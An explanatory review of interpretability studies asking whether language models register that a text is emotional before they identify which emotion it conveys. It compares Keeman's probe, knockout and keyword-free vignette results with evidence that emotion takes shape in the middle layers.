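# Whether language models detect emotional significance before they identify or name the emotion

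## What the question means and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting its next word or piece of a word. Researchers can record the activity inside the network while it processes a passage. For one such experiment, described in *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote a scene in which a kitchen table is laid for two. One plate is untouched, the coffee has gone cold, and a man's photo stands across the table beside a small urn. A human reader sees grief, but a program that counts emotion words finds almost nothing, because the scene never names an emotion and its only word on a list of pleasant and unpleasant words is "cold", which describes the coffee.

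A language model could resemble the reader or the program. If it resembles the reader, its internal activity might first represent the scene as emotional and represent the specific emotion, grief, only deeper in the network, or it might represent both at the same depth.

A text has *emotional significance* if something in it matters emotionally, whichever emotion it is. *Affect detection*, which Keeman calls "affect reception", means distinguishing emotional text from neutral text inside the model. *Emotion categorization* means identifying which emotion the text conveys, such as grief or rage. These terms describe information processing and don't imply that a model feels anything.

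### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). An embedding table then supplies a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. At this point the vector for "cold" is the same whether it describes coffee or a person.

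A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers; Google's Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and vectors of 3,584. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention lets each token position draw information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. This is how the vector at "urn" can contain information about the untouched plate mentioned earlier. The feed-forward part works on each position separately.

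Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) accordingly writes a layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The *residual stream* is the running vector at one token position, and layers only add to it. A signal that layer 3 adds is therefore still present at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. So finding an emotion signal at layer 20 does not alone show that layer 20 computed it.

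After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalizing step turns the scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but it uses only the last position's probabilities to choose the next token. It then appends that token to the text and runs again.

### Two meanings of "before", three of "label"

"Before" can refer to depth, meaning that a lower layer comes before a higher one within a single run. It can also refer to place in the text, meaning that a token position comes before the emotion word is written. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model writes "She felt grief". The model computes every layer at the position of "felt" before it produces the word "grief". An emotion signal in the last layer at "felt" is therefore early in the text, even though it is as late as possible in depth.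 It would be surprising if a model's activity did not carry some trace of an emotion just before producing its name, since the model uses that activity to predict the word. Most of the dispute is about whether detection precedes categorization in depth, which is an open empirical question.

To compare models of different sizes, researchers divide a layer's number by the total number of layers. Layer 4 therefore has a relative depth of 0.25 in a 16-layer model and about 0.10 in a 42-layer model. Papers number layers slightly differently. Keeman's layer 0 is the embedding, before any layer has run, while Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, uses "layer 0" for the residual stream after the first layer. This difference shifts relative depth by 0.06 in a 16-layer model, which matters for claims that a signal appears at the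 very start of the network.

"Emotion label" is worse, with three uses:

- a word in the input that names an emotion, such as "devastated";
- the class that a probe predicts, where the researchers supply the category "grief" and the model need never produce the word;
- a word readable in the model's output vocabulary, meaning that an internal vector, once projected onto the vocabulary, favours the token "grief".

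Hollowell measures this last kind by finding the depth at which an emotion's own word enters the top 10,000 of Gemma 2's 256,000 tokens. Keeman's kitchen scene has no label in the input, but a probe might still classify the model's activations as "grief" at a layer where the word itself ranks far from the top of the vocabulary. Because a model can identify an emotion at a layer without naming it there, a claim that it "labels" an emotion at some layer means little unless we know which kind of label is meant.

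### Linear probes

The workhorse of this research is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. They run each text through the model, save the residual stream at one layer, and attach the known answer (emotional or neutral). Then they fit the formula

P(emotional | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

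Here h is the saved activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ, converts the total into a probability: a total of 2 gives 0.88, 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. The formula is not specific to emotion, and *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses it layer by layer to detect hazards. A probe for several emotions has a separate set of weights for each.

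The score has to come from texts that were not used to train the classifier. One of Keeman's sets has 80 texts, and even the smallest model produces 2,048 numbers per text. With so many more numbers than texts, a linear classifier can fit almost any assignment of labels, even a random one. Keeman therefore splits the texts into five parts, trains on four (64 texts), tests on the remaining 16, and rotates until each part has been the test set. A good score on held-out texts shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

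Researchers must also choose which positions in the text to read from. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for choosing the last one, which is that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole input. Keeman's prompt asks for the emotion and ends in "Answer:", and the probe reads the vector at the colon. Hollowell instead averages over all positions from the fiftieth token of a story onward. The choice can affect how deep in the model a signal seems to appear, because a signal present at "urn" in layer 2 may need several more layers of attention to reach the colon.

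### AUROC and the layer-by-layer curve

Many of these studies report probe performance as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen emotional text above a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

If three emotional texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three neutral ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are nine ways to pair an emotional text with a neutral one. The emotional text scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Accuracy with a cut-off at 0.5 would be four out of six. AUROC needs no cut-off and depends only on ranking, so it would be 1 even if every emotional text scored 0.52 and every neutral text 0.51. Once a probe's AUROC reaches 1, it can't show whether the two groups separate further in higher layers.

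With eight emotions, researchers commonly compute the AUROC of each emotion against the other seven and average the results. Chance is still 0.5. Keeman compares eight-emotion AUROC scores with a baseline of 12.5 percent, which is the chance level for accuracy, so the scores look further above chance than they are.

Training a separate probe at each layer produces a curve of score against depth. *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) reports these curves for six emotions, with accuracy as the score. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on one set of event descriptions with no instruction in the prompt, accuracy starts at 0.36 in layer 0, rises to 0.65 by layer 3 and 0.70 in layer 8, and peaks at 0.73 in layer 16. It then stays between 0.70 and 0.73 through the final layer. The curve shows a steep rise followed by a long plateau.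 It hardly supports placing the emotion in a single layer, and the peak in particular rests on differences of two or three percentage points.

The problem is worse when scores reach the maximum. On a set of dialogues, the same model's score reaches 1.00 (rounded) in layer 16 and stays there through layer 31. The *first layer to reach the maximum* is 16, at relative depth 0.5. The *layer with the highest score* could be any of these sixteen layers, as late as relative depth 0.97, depending on the third decimal or how the software breaks ties. The second measure tends to give a later layer. Keeman reports the first measure for affect detection and the second for emotion categorization, so some of the gap between the two results may come from the difference in measures.

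### Other ways of looking inside

An *emotion vector* is computed by averaging a model's activations, not by training a classifier. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, uses a method that Sofroniew and colleagues devised for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude writes 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, 205,200 in all, without using the word for that emotion. The researcher averages the activations over the stories for one emotion, subtracts the average over all 171, and removes directions that dominate in neutral dialogue. Subtracting the overall average largely cancels anything that all emotional stories share, including a general signal of emotional significance. Emotion vectors are therefore suited to studying categorization but poorly suited to studying detection.

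*Activation patching* tests for cause and effect by copying activations from one run into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". It then processes the Colosseum sentence again, with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change in that context. Emotional passages seldom come in such closely matched pairs, but Maheswaran and Desarkar point out that the method ideally needs two inputs that differ only at the point of interest.

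In *steering*, researchers add a vector to the model's activations as it runs, changing h to h + αv, where v is a direction such as an emotion vector and α sets the strength. If the output shifts towards the emotion, the direction has some influence on what the model writes. Side effects are common because a direction for one concept often overlaps with others. Steering can be combined with patching. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of pleasant and unpleasant text, uses patching to find the layer with the strongest effect, then takes its steering vectors from that layer.

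The *logit lens* applies the model's final projection to a middle layer. The result is the prediction the model would make if nothing more were added to the residual stream (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). The method requires no training and outputs readable words. But a word that ranks first in layer 10 may be gone by layer 20. Middle layers also need not use the same coordinates as the output, so a layer can hold information that the lens does not turn into any sensible word. Failing to find "grief" with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that grief is absent.

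### Valence and arousal

Some distinctions are more specific than "something emotional" but less specific than "grief." Psychologists have long described emotions by *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and *arousal*, how intense or activated they are. Rage and grief are both unpleasant, but rage usually involves more arousal; contentment is pleasant and calm. Charles Osgood's studies of word meaning in the 1950s found similar dimensions among the main ones underlying people's judgments, and James Russell later arranged emotions in a circle according to their valence and arousal.

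The valence and arousal axes also appear in models. Across six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell found that the main direction of variation among the 171 emotion vectors correlates with human valence ratings at 0.71 to 0.78. The second direction correlates with arousal less strongly and less consistently, at 0.36 to 0.67. A model could therefore separate pleasant from unpleasant text before it separates grief from rage, and a simple contrast between detecting and categorizing would miss that stage.

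### The word or the emotion

All these methods share a weakness that comes from their input texts. A probe that responds to "I was devastated" may be detecting the emotion or only the word "devastated". Keeman (2026) argues in *AIPsy-Affect* that the usual test collections, such as the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, cannot distinguish the two because they contain words that signal the emotion. On such texts, the claim that a model represents anger at a given layer fits the data no better than the weaker claim that it represents words for anger there. The same problem affects steering, since a vector for desperation might represent only the vocabulary of desperation.

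Emotion words in the test text could hide a delay between detecting emotional significance and identifying the emotion. The embeddings of "furious" and "devastated" differ before any layer has run, so a model can use the words themselves to categorize the emotion without inferring it from context.

Keeman's remedy is *keyword-free text*, which conveys an emotion through the situation alone. A passage about rage may not contain "fury", "furious", "livid" or other close synonyms, or phrases like "lost his temper". This is stricter than the rule for Hollowell's stories, which bars only the emotion's own word and its obvious variants. Removing the keywords prevents a model from relying on explicit emotion words, but it could still rely on other words associated with an emotion. "Urn", for example, names no emotion but appears more often in sad texts than in happy ones, so a model could use that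 association without understanding the scene.

There are three views of the order in which language models detect and identify emotion. Keeman holds that models detect affect in the early layers and categorize the emotion in deeper ones. A second view is that emotion takes shape gradually up to the middle of the network, which is consistent with Tak and colleagues (2025), who located it in the intermediate layers. The third possibility is that the order varies with the model and the emotion. Maheswaran and Desarkar did not test this, because their probes distinguish six emotions from one another but not emotional text from neutral text. They did find that the type of instruction in the prompt is a key factor in which layers represent emotion, although they also report a common representation in the later layers that holds across datasets.

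## The case that detection comes first

The view that detection comes first rests mainly on one study, *Whether, Not Which*, which Keeman released in March 2026. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, argues that a depression screening test is worthless if it picks up only the patients who say "I am depressed", and holds the "emotion circuits" that earlier researchers reported to the same standard. The study therefore gave the same models emotional texts with and without emotion words, and compared what a probe could decode from the activations in each case.

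### The texts, the models and the prompt

The keyword-rich set has 80 texts, ten for each of eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each is the most intense form of one of the eight primary emotions in psychologist Robert Plutchik's scheme, as rage is of anger. The texts come from crowd-enVENT, a public collection in which people describe an event that made them feel a particular emotion. Keeman says the texts contain explicit emotion vocabulary, such as "I was devastated".

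The author wrote all 96 vignettes in the keyword-free set. The rules exclude emotion words and any description of what a character feels inside. Each emotion appears in three topics, with four vignettes per topic. Grief, for instance, follows from a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. If every grief vignette were about a death, researchers couldn't tell whether a probe that scored well was recognizing grief or only death.

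Another 96 texts are neutral, each matched to a vignette on the same topic. Keeman prints one such pair in AIPsy-Affect, the larger collection that grew out of this one. In the emotional version, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the father sorts the same kind of papers, the fund has grown by four percent, and the brother is only a co-signatory. The close match makes the detection test harder. If the neutral texts were weather reports, almost any difference in subject or style would be enough to separate the two groups.

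The study covers Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The last number in each name is the approximate parameter count in billions. Each model comes in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. The whole study ran on a laptop, so other researchers can repeat it without expensive hardware.

The prompt follows a format that Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. It contains two worked examples, the target text, and then "Answer:". Keeman's probes read the activations at the final colon. Tak and colleagues expected the emotion signal to be strongest at the last token because that position directly determines the next word. When they probed the last five tokens in the tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the signal did grow from the earlier tokens to the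 later ones. Since the colon's starting vector is the same in every prompt, any emotion information a probe finds there must have come from earlier positions through attention.

The two worked examples both contain emotion words, which could contaminate the result for the keyword-free texts, so Keeman reran the smallest tuned model without any examples. Detection stayed at an AUROC of 1.000, and the score for telling the eight emotions apart was 0.938, compared with 0.934 with the examples, so the signal evidently comes from the target text.

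### Detection reaches its ceiling within six layers

Linear probes distinguished the 96 vignettes from the 96 neutral texts almost without error in all six models. The AUROC was 1.000 for every model, although one of the paper's listings gives 0.999 for the tuned Gemma. The probes might have succeeded because the vignettes are more vivid than their neutral counterparts, so Keeman tested the probe on 24 vivid but unemotional narratives. It classed none of them as emotional.

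The table shows where in each model detection reaches its ceiling, and how well probes told the eight emotions apart.

| Model | Detection reaches its ceiling | Best layer for categorization, with keywords | Categorization AUROC, with keywords | Categorization AUROC, without keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, tuned | layer 4 of 16 | 11 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 1B, base | layer 6 of 16 | 12 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
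| Llama 8B, tuned | layer 3 of 32 | 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama 8B, base | layer 4 of 32 | 18 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 9B, tuned | layer 4 of 42 | 22 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Gemma 9B, base | layer 5 of 42 | 33 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

Detection is complete at a relative depth between 0.09 and 0.38. The range is narrow when counted in layers, since every model completes it between layer 3 and layer 6. In the tuned 8B model, three rounds of attention are enough to give the colon token the information that distinguishes an emptied college fund from a growing one.

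Categorization peaks much later. When the text contains keywords, the best layer for categorization is never earlier than about halfway through the model, and Keeman also places categorization in the middle to late layers when there are no keywords. Comparing the first layer where detection reaches its ceiling with the layer where categorization scores highest can exaggerate the gap, and the 32 for the tuned 8B model probably reflects a near-tie among layers on a plateau. The gap is large even allowing for this. In the tuned Gemma, for example, detection reaches its ceiling at layer 4 and categorization peaks at layer 22.

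### What the missing words cost

With keywords, the probes sort the eight emotions nearly perfectly. Without keywords they still do well, but their performance drops, most of all in the smallest models. The AUROC falls from 0.999 to 0.933 in the tuned 1B model and from 1.000 to 0.989 in the best model, the base Gemma.

Because the scores are so close to 1, these drops are easier to judge as error rates. At 0.999, the probe ranks about one pair of texts in a thousand in the wrong order. At 0.933 it gets about one pair in fifteen wrong, and at 0.989 about one in ninety. Removing the keywords therefore raises the error rate quite a lot for the small model and much less for the large one.

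Keeman ran the same comparison between texts with and without keywords on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the feed-forward outputs of the six models. The difference was statistically significant in 12 of the 18 comparisons.

The argument for two mechanisms starts from this contrast. Categorization matches detection at the ceiling when the text contains emotion words, but it slips without them, while detection does not. The paper gives no detection score for the keyword-rich texts, which have no neutral partners, but keywords could not improve on the 1.000 that detection scores without them.

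The gap between the two scores is 4.6 to 6.7 percentage points in the 1B models and 1.1 to 1.9 points in the larger ones. Keeman concludes that increasing a model's size makes its emotion categories less dependent on explicit vocabulary. Nearly all of the improvement happens between 1B and 8B, and three sizes from two model families are weak evidence of a trend. Still, the gap shrinks with size in both base and tuned versions.

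### Moving a probe from one kind of text to the other

A probe that sorts keyword-rich texts and one that sorts vignettes could rely on entirely different signals. To test this, Keeman trained an eight-emotion probe on one set and tested it on the other without retraining. If the model represented grief named by a word and grief implied by a situation in unrelated ways, the probe would score around 0.5.

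The scores are far higher than that in both directions. Probes trained on keyword-rich texts score between 0.809 and 0.943 on the vignettes, and probes trained on the vignettes score between 0.924 and 0.961 on the keyword-rich texts. The two kinds of text must therefore share much of their representation.

The second direction also works better in every model. In the tuned 1B model it scores 0.924, against 0.809 for the first, a difference of 11.5 points. In the larger models the difference is between 1.5 and 3.5 points. Keeman explains this by what each probe could learn in training. A probe trained on texts that contain "furious" can put weight on features of that word, which are missing from the vignettes. A probe trained on vignettes has to use what the situation alone supplies, which is still present when someone adds the word. On this reading, the keyword-free texts yield a purer emotion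 signal that already includes most of what the keywords contribute.

Part of the asymmetry arises because keyword-rich texts are easier for any probe to classify, which helps the vignette-trained probe when it is tested on them. A fairer comparison measures how far each transferred probe falls below a native probe, meaning one trained on the same kind of text used in the test. In the tuned 1B model, the keyword-trained probe scores 12.4 points below the native probe on the vignettes (0.809 against 0.933), and the vignette-trained probe scores 7.5 points below the native probe on keyword-rich texts (0.924 against 0.999). The remaining asymmetry is about 5 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.2 points in the four larger models. The case for a purer signal is therefore reasonable for the 1B models but weak for the others.

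### Knocking out layers

A knockout experiment tests which parts of the model the task depends on. The researcher sets the output of one attention or feed-forward part to zero, runs the rest of the model, and checks whether it still gives the right emotion.

The tuned 1B model depends heavily on the attention output of layer 9. When Keeman removed it, accuracy dropped by 52.5 percent on keyword-rich texts and by 91.7 percent on the vignettes. Tak and colleagues had already tested the same tuned model on texts from crowd-enVENT and found that zeroing attention in layers 9 to 11 did the most damage.

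Removing layer 9 does the most damage, but accuracy on the vignettes depends on many other layers too. Keeman calls a layer critical if removing it lowers accuracy by more than 20 percent. In the tuned 1B model, one of the 16 attention layers is critical for keyword-rich texts, while 12 are critical for the vignettes (13 by another count in the same paper). Among the feed-forward layers, 4 are critical for keyword-rich texts and 14 for the vignettes. The base version of the model is less fragile but follows the same pattern, with 2 critical attention layers for keyword-rich texts and 7 for the vignettes. Replacing a layer's output with random noise instead of zeros gives higher counts but the same contrast.

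Keeman interprets this as a difference in how much processing the model needs. When the text contains an emotion word, the model can pick up the category from a few places and doesn't need most of its layers. Without the word, a small model has to work out the category from the situation, and losing almost any layer spoils the result.

In the larger models, hardly any single layer is critical for either kind of text. The 8B models have at most one critical attention layer and four critical feed-forward layers. The 9B models have none, except that the base version has two critical feed-forward layers on the vignettes. Keeman attributes this to larger models spreading the work over many layers, so others can make up for a missing one.

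Layer 9 is five layers above the point where detection is already complete in the same model, so naming the emotion depends on a step that comes after the probe can tell emotional text from neutral text. The knockouts don't test detection, though, because the score counts only correct emotion names. Early layers also matter for naming, since 14 of the 16 feed-forward layers are critical for the vignettes, and these must include at least two of the first four.

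Keeman also measured how much attention goes to emotion keywords in the two sets. The sets hardly differ in the early layers. Most of the difference is in layers 6 to 12 of the 1B models, 12 to 18 of the 8B models and 16 to 28 of the 9B models, at or after the depth where detection saturates. This is consistent with the models using emotion words mainly for categorizing. The effect is modest, because in both sets most attention at the colon goes to the marker that opens the text, to punctuation and to words from the prompt and its worked examples.

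### Base models detect as well as tuned ones

Base models detect emotion as well as models tuned to be considerate assistants, with both scoring 1.000. On the vignettes, the base models sort the eight emotions slightly better in all three base-tuned pairs (0.954 against 0.933 in the 1B models, and less than a point apart in the others). The tuned models reach the detection ceiling one or two layers earlier. Keeman concludes that learning to predict text is enough to produce the emotion signal, and that later training at most rearranges it.

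The evidence for rearrangement comes from which texts lie close together in the model's activations. The silhouette score measures this grouping. It runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when items lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. In the base 8B model, the texts group more by whether they contain keywords (0.117) than by emotion (0.044). In the tuned 8B model, they group more by emotion (0.091) than by keywords (0.066), so grief conveyed by a keyword and grief conveyed by a situation have moved closer together.

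Gemma shows the opposite pattern, with the base model grouping by emotion and the tuned model grouping by keywords. All of these scores are close to zero, so neither grouping is strong. Keeman suggests that tuning's effect on the geometry may depend on the model family. The evidence so far shows no general rule, and the finding that the signal exists before any tuning is firmer.

### The two-mechanism claim

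Keeman infers from these results that language models process emotional text with two mechanisms. *Affect reception* works without keywords, is complete in the early layers, and is as accurate in a model with one billion parameters as in one with nine billion. *Emotion categorization* then maps the detected affect to a specific emotion. It happens in the middle to late layers, improves with model size, and is easily disrupted in small models when a layer is removed. Keywords help only with categorization, as "categorization shortcuts, not prerequisites for emotional detection".

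Keeman also argues that deciding whether something in a text matters emotionally is a simpler computation than deciding which of eight emotions it conveys, so detection should appear earlier, be more robust and depend less on surface features. The paper presents a patching experiment as causal evidence that the two computations are separable, and compares them to fast and slow pathways in the human brain.

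According to Keeman, the idea that emotion circuits merely spot keywords has been refuted, and the circuits that Tak and colleagues and others reported are real. But Keeman argues that those researchers treated detecting emotional significance and identifying the emotion as one computation, because both succeed on keyword-rich texts and so can't be distinguished there. If Keeman is right, a message to a crisis chatbot that avoids every word for distress would still trigger the detection signal, even in a small model.

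The claim has two parts that need separate support: detection happens before identification, and the two use different mechanisms. The depth figures bear directly on the order. They don't establish that there are two mechanisms, because a single process that gradually refines its representation of a text could also make "emotional" readable at layer 4 and "grief" readable only at layer 12. Keeman's evidence for two mechanisms comes from the keyword removal, knockout and patching results.

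Keido Labs, Keeman's research group in Liverpool, has since made a stronger and more precise claim than the one in the March paper. Its website lists an ongoing follow-up called "Orthogonal Subspaces", with the claim that detection and categorization occupy perpendicular directions in the residual stream. If so, one could shift an activation along the detection direction without changing a categorization probe's output. The site gives no data to support the claim. The group also announces a version of Gemma with its affect-recognition circuits suppressed. This version would allow a direct test, since if Gemma names emotions by mapping detected affect to categories, it should get worse at naming them once the detection is gone.

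### The limits the author concedes

The most serious limit is that one person wrote all 96 vignettes and no panel of human readers checked them. Keeman cites earlier collections of emotional vignettes whose readers identified the intended emotion more than 80 percent of the time, but has no such figure for this one. In defence, Keeman points out that a keyword-based program finds almost nothing emotional in the texts, that the vignettes for each emotion cover several topics, and that anyone can inspect the published material. Keeman also argues that the models' near-perfect detection confirms the vignettes' emotional significance, but this is close to circular because the vignettes are supposed to test the models.

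The missing panel affects categorization more than detection. Almost everyone would agree that an emptied college fund is more emotional than a growing one. It is less obvious whether a vignette conveys admiration or amazement, and if human readers also disagree, some of the probe's errors may come from ambiguity in the texts. In April, Keeman made the same concession about the enlarged collection and called a replication with several clinicians a priority.

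The models are also small, with at most about nine billion parameters, and Keeman leaves open whether the trends continue, level off or change character in models above 70 billion. If the drop in performance from removing keywords keeps shrinking as models grow, it could become too small to measure in a much larger model, and the contrast that revealed two mechanisms would disappear.

Finally, the tests of geometry had too little data. Keeman tested whether vignettes of the same emotion, such as grief, lie closer to one another across topics than to vignettes of other emotions, which would show that emotion rather than topic organizes the activations. None of the 48 tests, one for each of eight emotions in six models, was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Grief came closest to significance, with uncorrected p-values of 0.006 in the tuned 8B model and 0.004 in the base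 Gemma.

With four vignettes per topic, these tests could reliably detect only differences of 0.009 or more in cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two activation vectors point in the same direction. The observed differences were mostly between 0.001 and 0.005. A real effect of that size would have reached significance only 20 to 40 percent of the time, so the failure to find one is weak evidence either way. Keeman estimates that about three times as many vignettes would be enough.

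## The case that emotion takes shape in the middle layers

Keeman's probes separate emotional from neutral text within the first six layers. The rival view is that such an early signal mostly reflects the tone of individual words. On this view, early layers register that "devastated" is negative and "party" is pleasant, and the model works out the situation's emotional meaning only later, once attention has combined the words. There is good evidence that the specific emotion becomes usable around the middle of the network, but it is harder to show that the earlier layers hold nothing beyond word tone.

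### The step around layer 10

Tak and colleagues probed ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families on the 6,800 event descriptions in crowd-enVENT, the collection from which Keeman later drew the keyword-rich set. Each writer had reported one of 13 emotions, including "neutral". The models matched the writers' labels at least about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for human readers and 7 percent by chance. For each model, the researchers kept only the texts it labelled correctly, which numbered at least 2,700. That makes sense for studying how a model reaches a correct answer, but it probably favours texts whose emotion is obvious.

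Tak and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last token at every layer, separately for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. In the tuned Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on the residual stream climbs until layer 10 of 16 and then hardly changes. Accuracy on the feed-forward outputs follows almost the same curve, while accuracy on the attention outputs rises less evenly. In the other models, accuracy also levels off around the middle layers. The researchers conclude that a model's answer is largely determined by that point.

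A linear probe's accuracy can rise across layers because the model is adding information about the emotion, or because information it already had is becoming readable to a linear classifier. When the researchers replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, accuracy in the early layers of the 1B model improved considerably, although it still peaked around layer 10. So part of the rise comes from a change in how the model encodes the emotion.

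Activation patching gives firmer evidence that something happens near layer 10. The researchers copied activations at the last token from one text into another with a different emotion, then checked whether the model named the first text's emotion. In the 1B model, copying the residual stream had no effect in early layers but usually transferred the emotion from about layer 10 onward. Success in the last layers is unsurprising, since the residual stream there contains nearly everything that determines the next word. The results for single components are more informative, because copying the attention outputs worked only around layers 9 to 11, and copying the feed-forward outputs worked only in slightly later layers.

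Tak and colleagues infer that attention in the middle layers gathers emotional information from the rest of the text into the last position, and that the feed-forward parts then process it. The attention patterns fit this account, since the last token attends mostly to syntax in the early layers and first attends to emotionally important words in layer 9. Removing the attention output of a layer after layer 10 makes little difference, even when it is removed at every position in the text. As a control, they used an otherwise similar prompt that asked for the first word of each text. The final layers mattered most for that task, so the model does not work out every answer in its middle layers.

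However, these experiments locate the layer where the emotion reaches the last token, which may be later than the layer where the model identifies it. Even if the vectors at the story's words already represented grief at layer 3, patching the last token at layer 3 would still fail, because attention at layer 9 would bring in information from the original story and overwrite the change.

The exact location is also less certain than the 1B results suggest. Maheswaran and Desarkar had little success patching attention or feed-forward outputs, even across five layers at once, and could transfer emotions reliably only through the residual stream. They conclude that the information is spread over many layers. Tak and colleagues also succeed more often in the 1B model when they patch three or five layers instead of one.

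### Building an emotion from judgments about the situation

If a model assembles an emotion from parts, it should represent those parts. Tak and colleagues took their candidate parts from appraisal theory, which holds that people's emotions depend on how they evaluate a situation. For example, people tend to feel anger about an unpleasant event that someone else caused and guilt about one they caused themselves. The writers in crowd-enVENT had rated the events they described on qualities like these. The person who baked a strawberry cobbler, for instance, gave the event the top score for pleasantness and the bottom score for other people's responsibility, and reported pride.

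The researchers trained probes to predict these ratings from the activations of the 1B model. As with the emotions, accuracy rose until about layer 10 and then levelled off. They then changed one appraisal at a time. For each appraisal direction v, they removed whatever it shared with the other appraisal directions, which left a vector z, and added z to the activation x with strength β:

x → x + β · z / ‖z‖

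At layer 9, the effects match the theory. Raising other people's responsibility makes the model answer "anger" more often, and lowering it makes the model answer "guilt" more often. Raising pleasantness increases both "joy" and "pride". Raising pleasantness while lowering other people's responsibility makes the model answer "pride" instead of "joy".

The same changes don't work in other layers. In early layers, a strong push towards pleasantness could even reduce the share of joy and pride, and in late layers the push had little effect. Tak and colleagues think the middle layers overwrite early changes, while the appraisal and emotion directions have become nearly perpendicular by the final layers. They acknowledge that appraisals might accompany emotions inside the model without causing them. Still, the layer 9 results are what we would expect if the model combined judgments about pleasantness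 and responsibility into an emotion at about that depth.

### Accuracy at five depths

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) used far more text. The researchers started with 300,000 Reddit comments and had a language model, Qwen3-32B, sort them into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. To get enough emotional examples, they also had it rewrite neutral comments with a given emotion and invent about 60,000 new ones. The final dataset had about 400,000 utterances. They trained small neural networks as probes at five depths in two models.

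| Depth | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (embedding) | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| 25% | 0.636 | 0.736 |
| 50% | 0.721 | 0.776 |
| 75% | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| 100% | 0.788 | 0.767 |

The probe scores one in seven at layer 0, which is chance, because it reads only the last token. Each comment sits inside the model's chat template, so the last token is always the same formatting marker. Like the colon in Keeman's prompt, it starts with the same vector whatever the comment says. A probe that receives the same input for every comment must give the same answer for every comment, and with equal numbers in the seven classes, that answer is right one time in seven. The score therefore doesn't show that the embeddings lack emotional information, since the comment's words already have different embeddings at their own positions, which the probe doesn't read.

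Accuracy peaks halfway through Llama and three quarters of the way through Qwen, but most of the rise comes much earlier. At 25 percent depth, accuracy has already made 94 percent of its eventual gain over chance in Llama and 75 percent in Qwen. Zhang and Zhong did not probe between the embedding and layer 7 in Llama or layer 9 in Qwen, the range where Keeman places detection. Their seven-way score also mixes detection with categorization, since "neutral" is one of the classes. If the models could distinguish only emotional from neutral text at 25 percent depth, they would score well below 0.64, so both can already distinguish many of the emotions by then.

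Another weakness is that the labels come from Qwen3-32B, so the scores partly measure how well a probe reproduces another model's classifications. One of the probed models, Qwen3-4B, is from the same family as the labeling model. Zhang and Zhong acknowledge this possible circularity.

### An apparent counterexample

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite. They probed tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a probe on the last token worked best in the middle layers. In the 8B model, for example, it scored 0.953 at layer 14 on one set of reviews. For tweets labelled with six emotions, the best last-token score in that model was only 0.689, at layer 4.

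They then gave the classifier the average, maximum and minimum of each number in the vectors across all the tokens. Accuracy on the tweets jumped to 0.869, and the best result now came from layer 0, which in their numbering is the output of the first layer. In the smaller models, layer 1 gave the best result, though in the 1B model a different classifier did equally well at layer 10.

The first layer of a 32-layer model is enough to classify 87 percent of these tweets. DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained specifically for the task, scored only slightly higher, at 0.877. A single layer leaves little room for working out a situation, so most of the tweets can probably be classified from their words. The result is therefore probably weak evidence against the view that emotion takes shape in the middle. Pooling also weakens the contrast with sentiment, since the 8B model's scores on the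 same film reviews were almost identical at layer 3 (0.9605) and layer 14 (0.9599).

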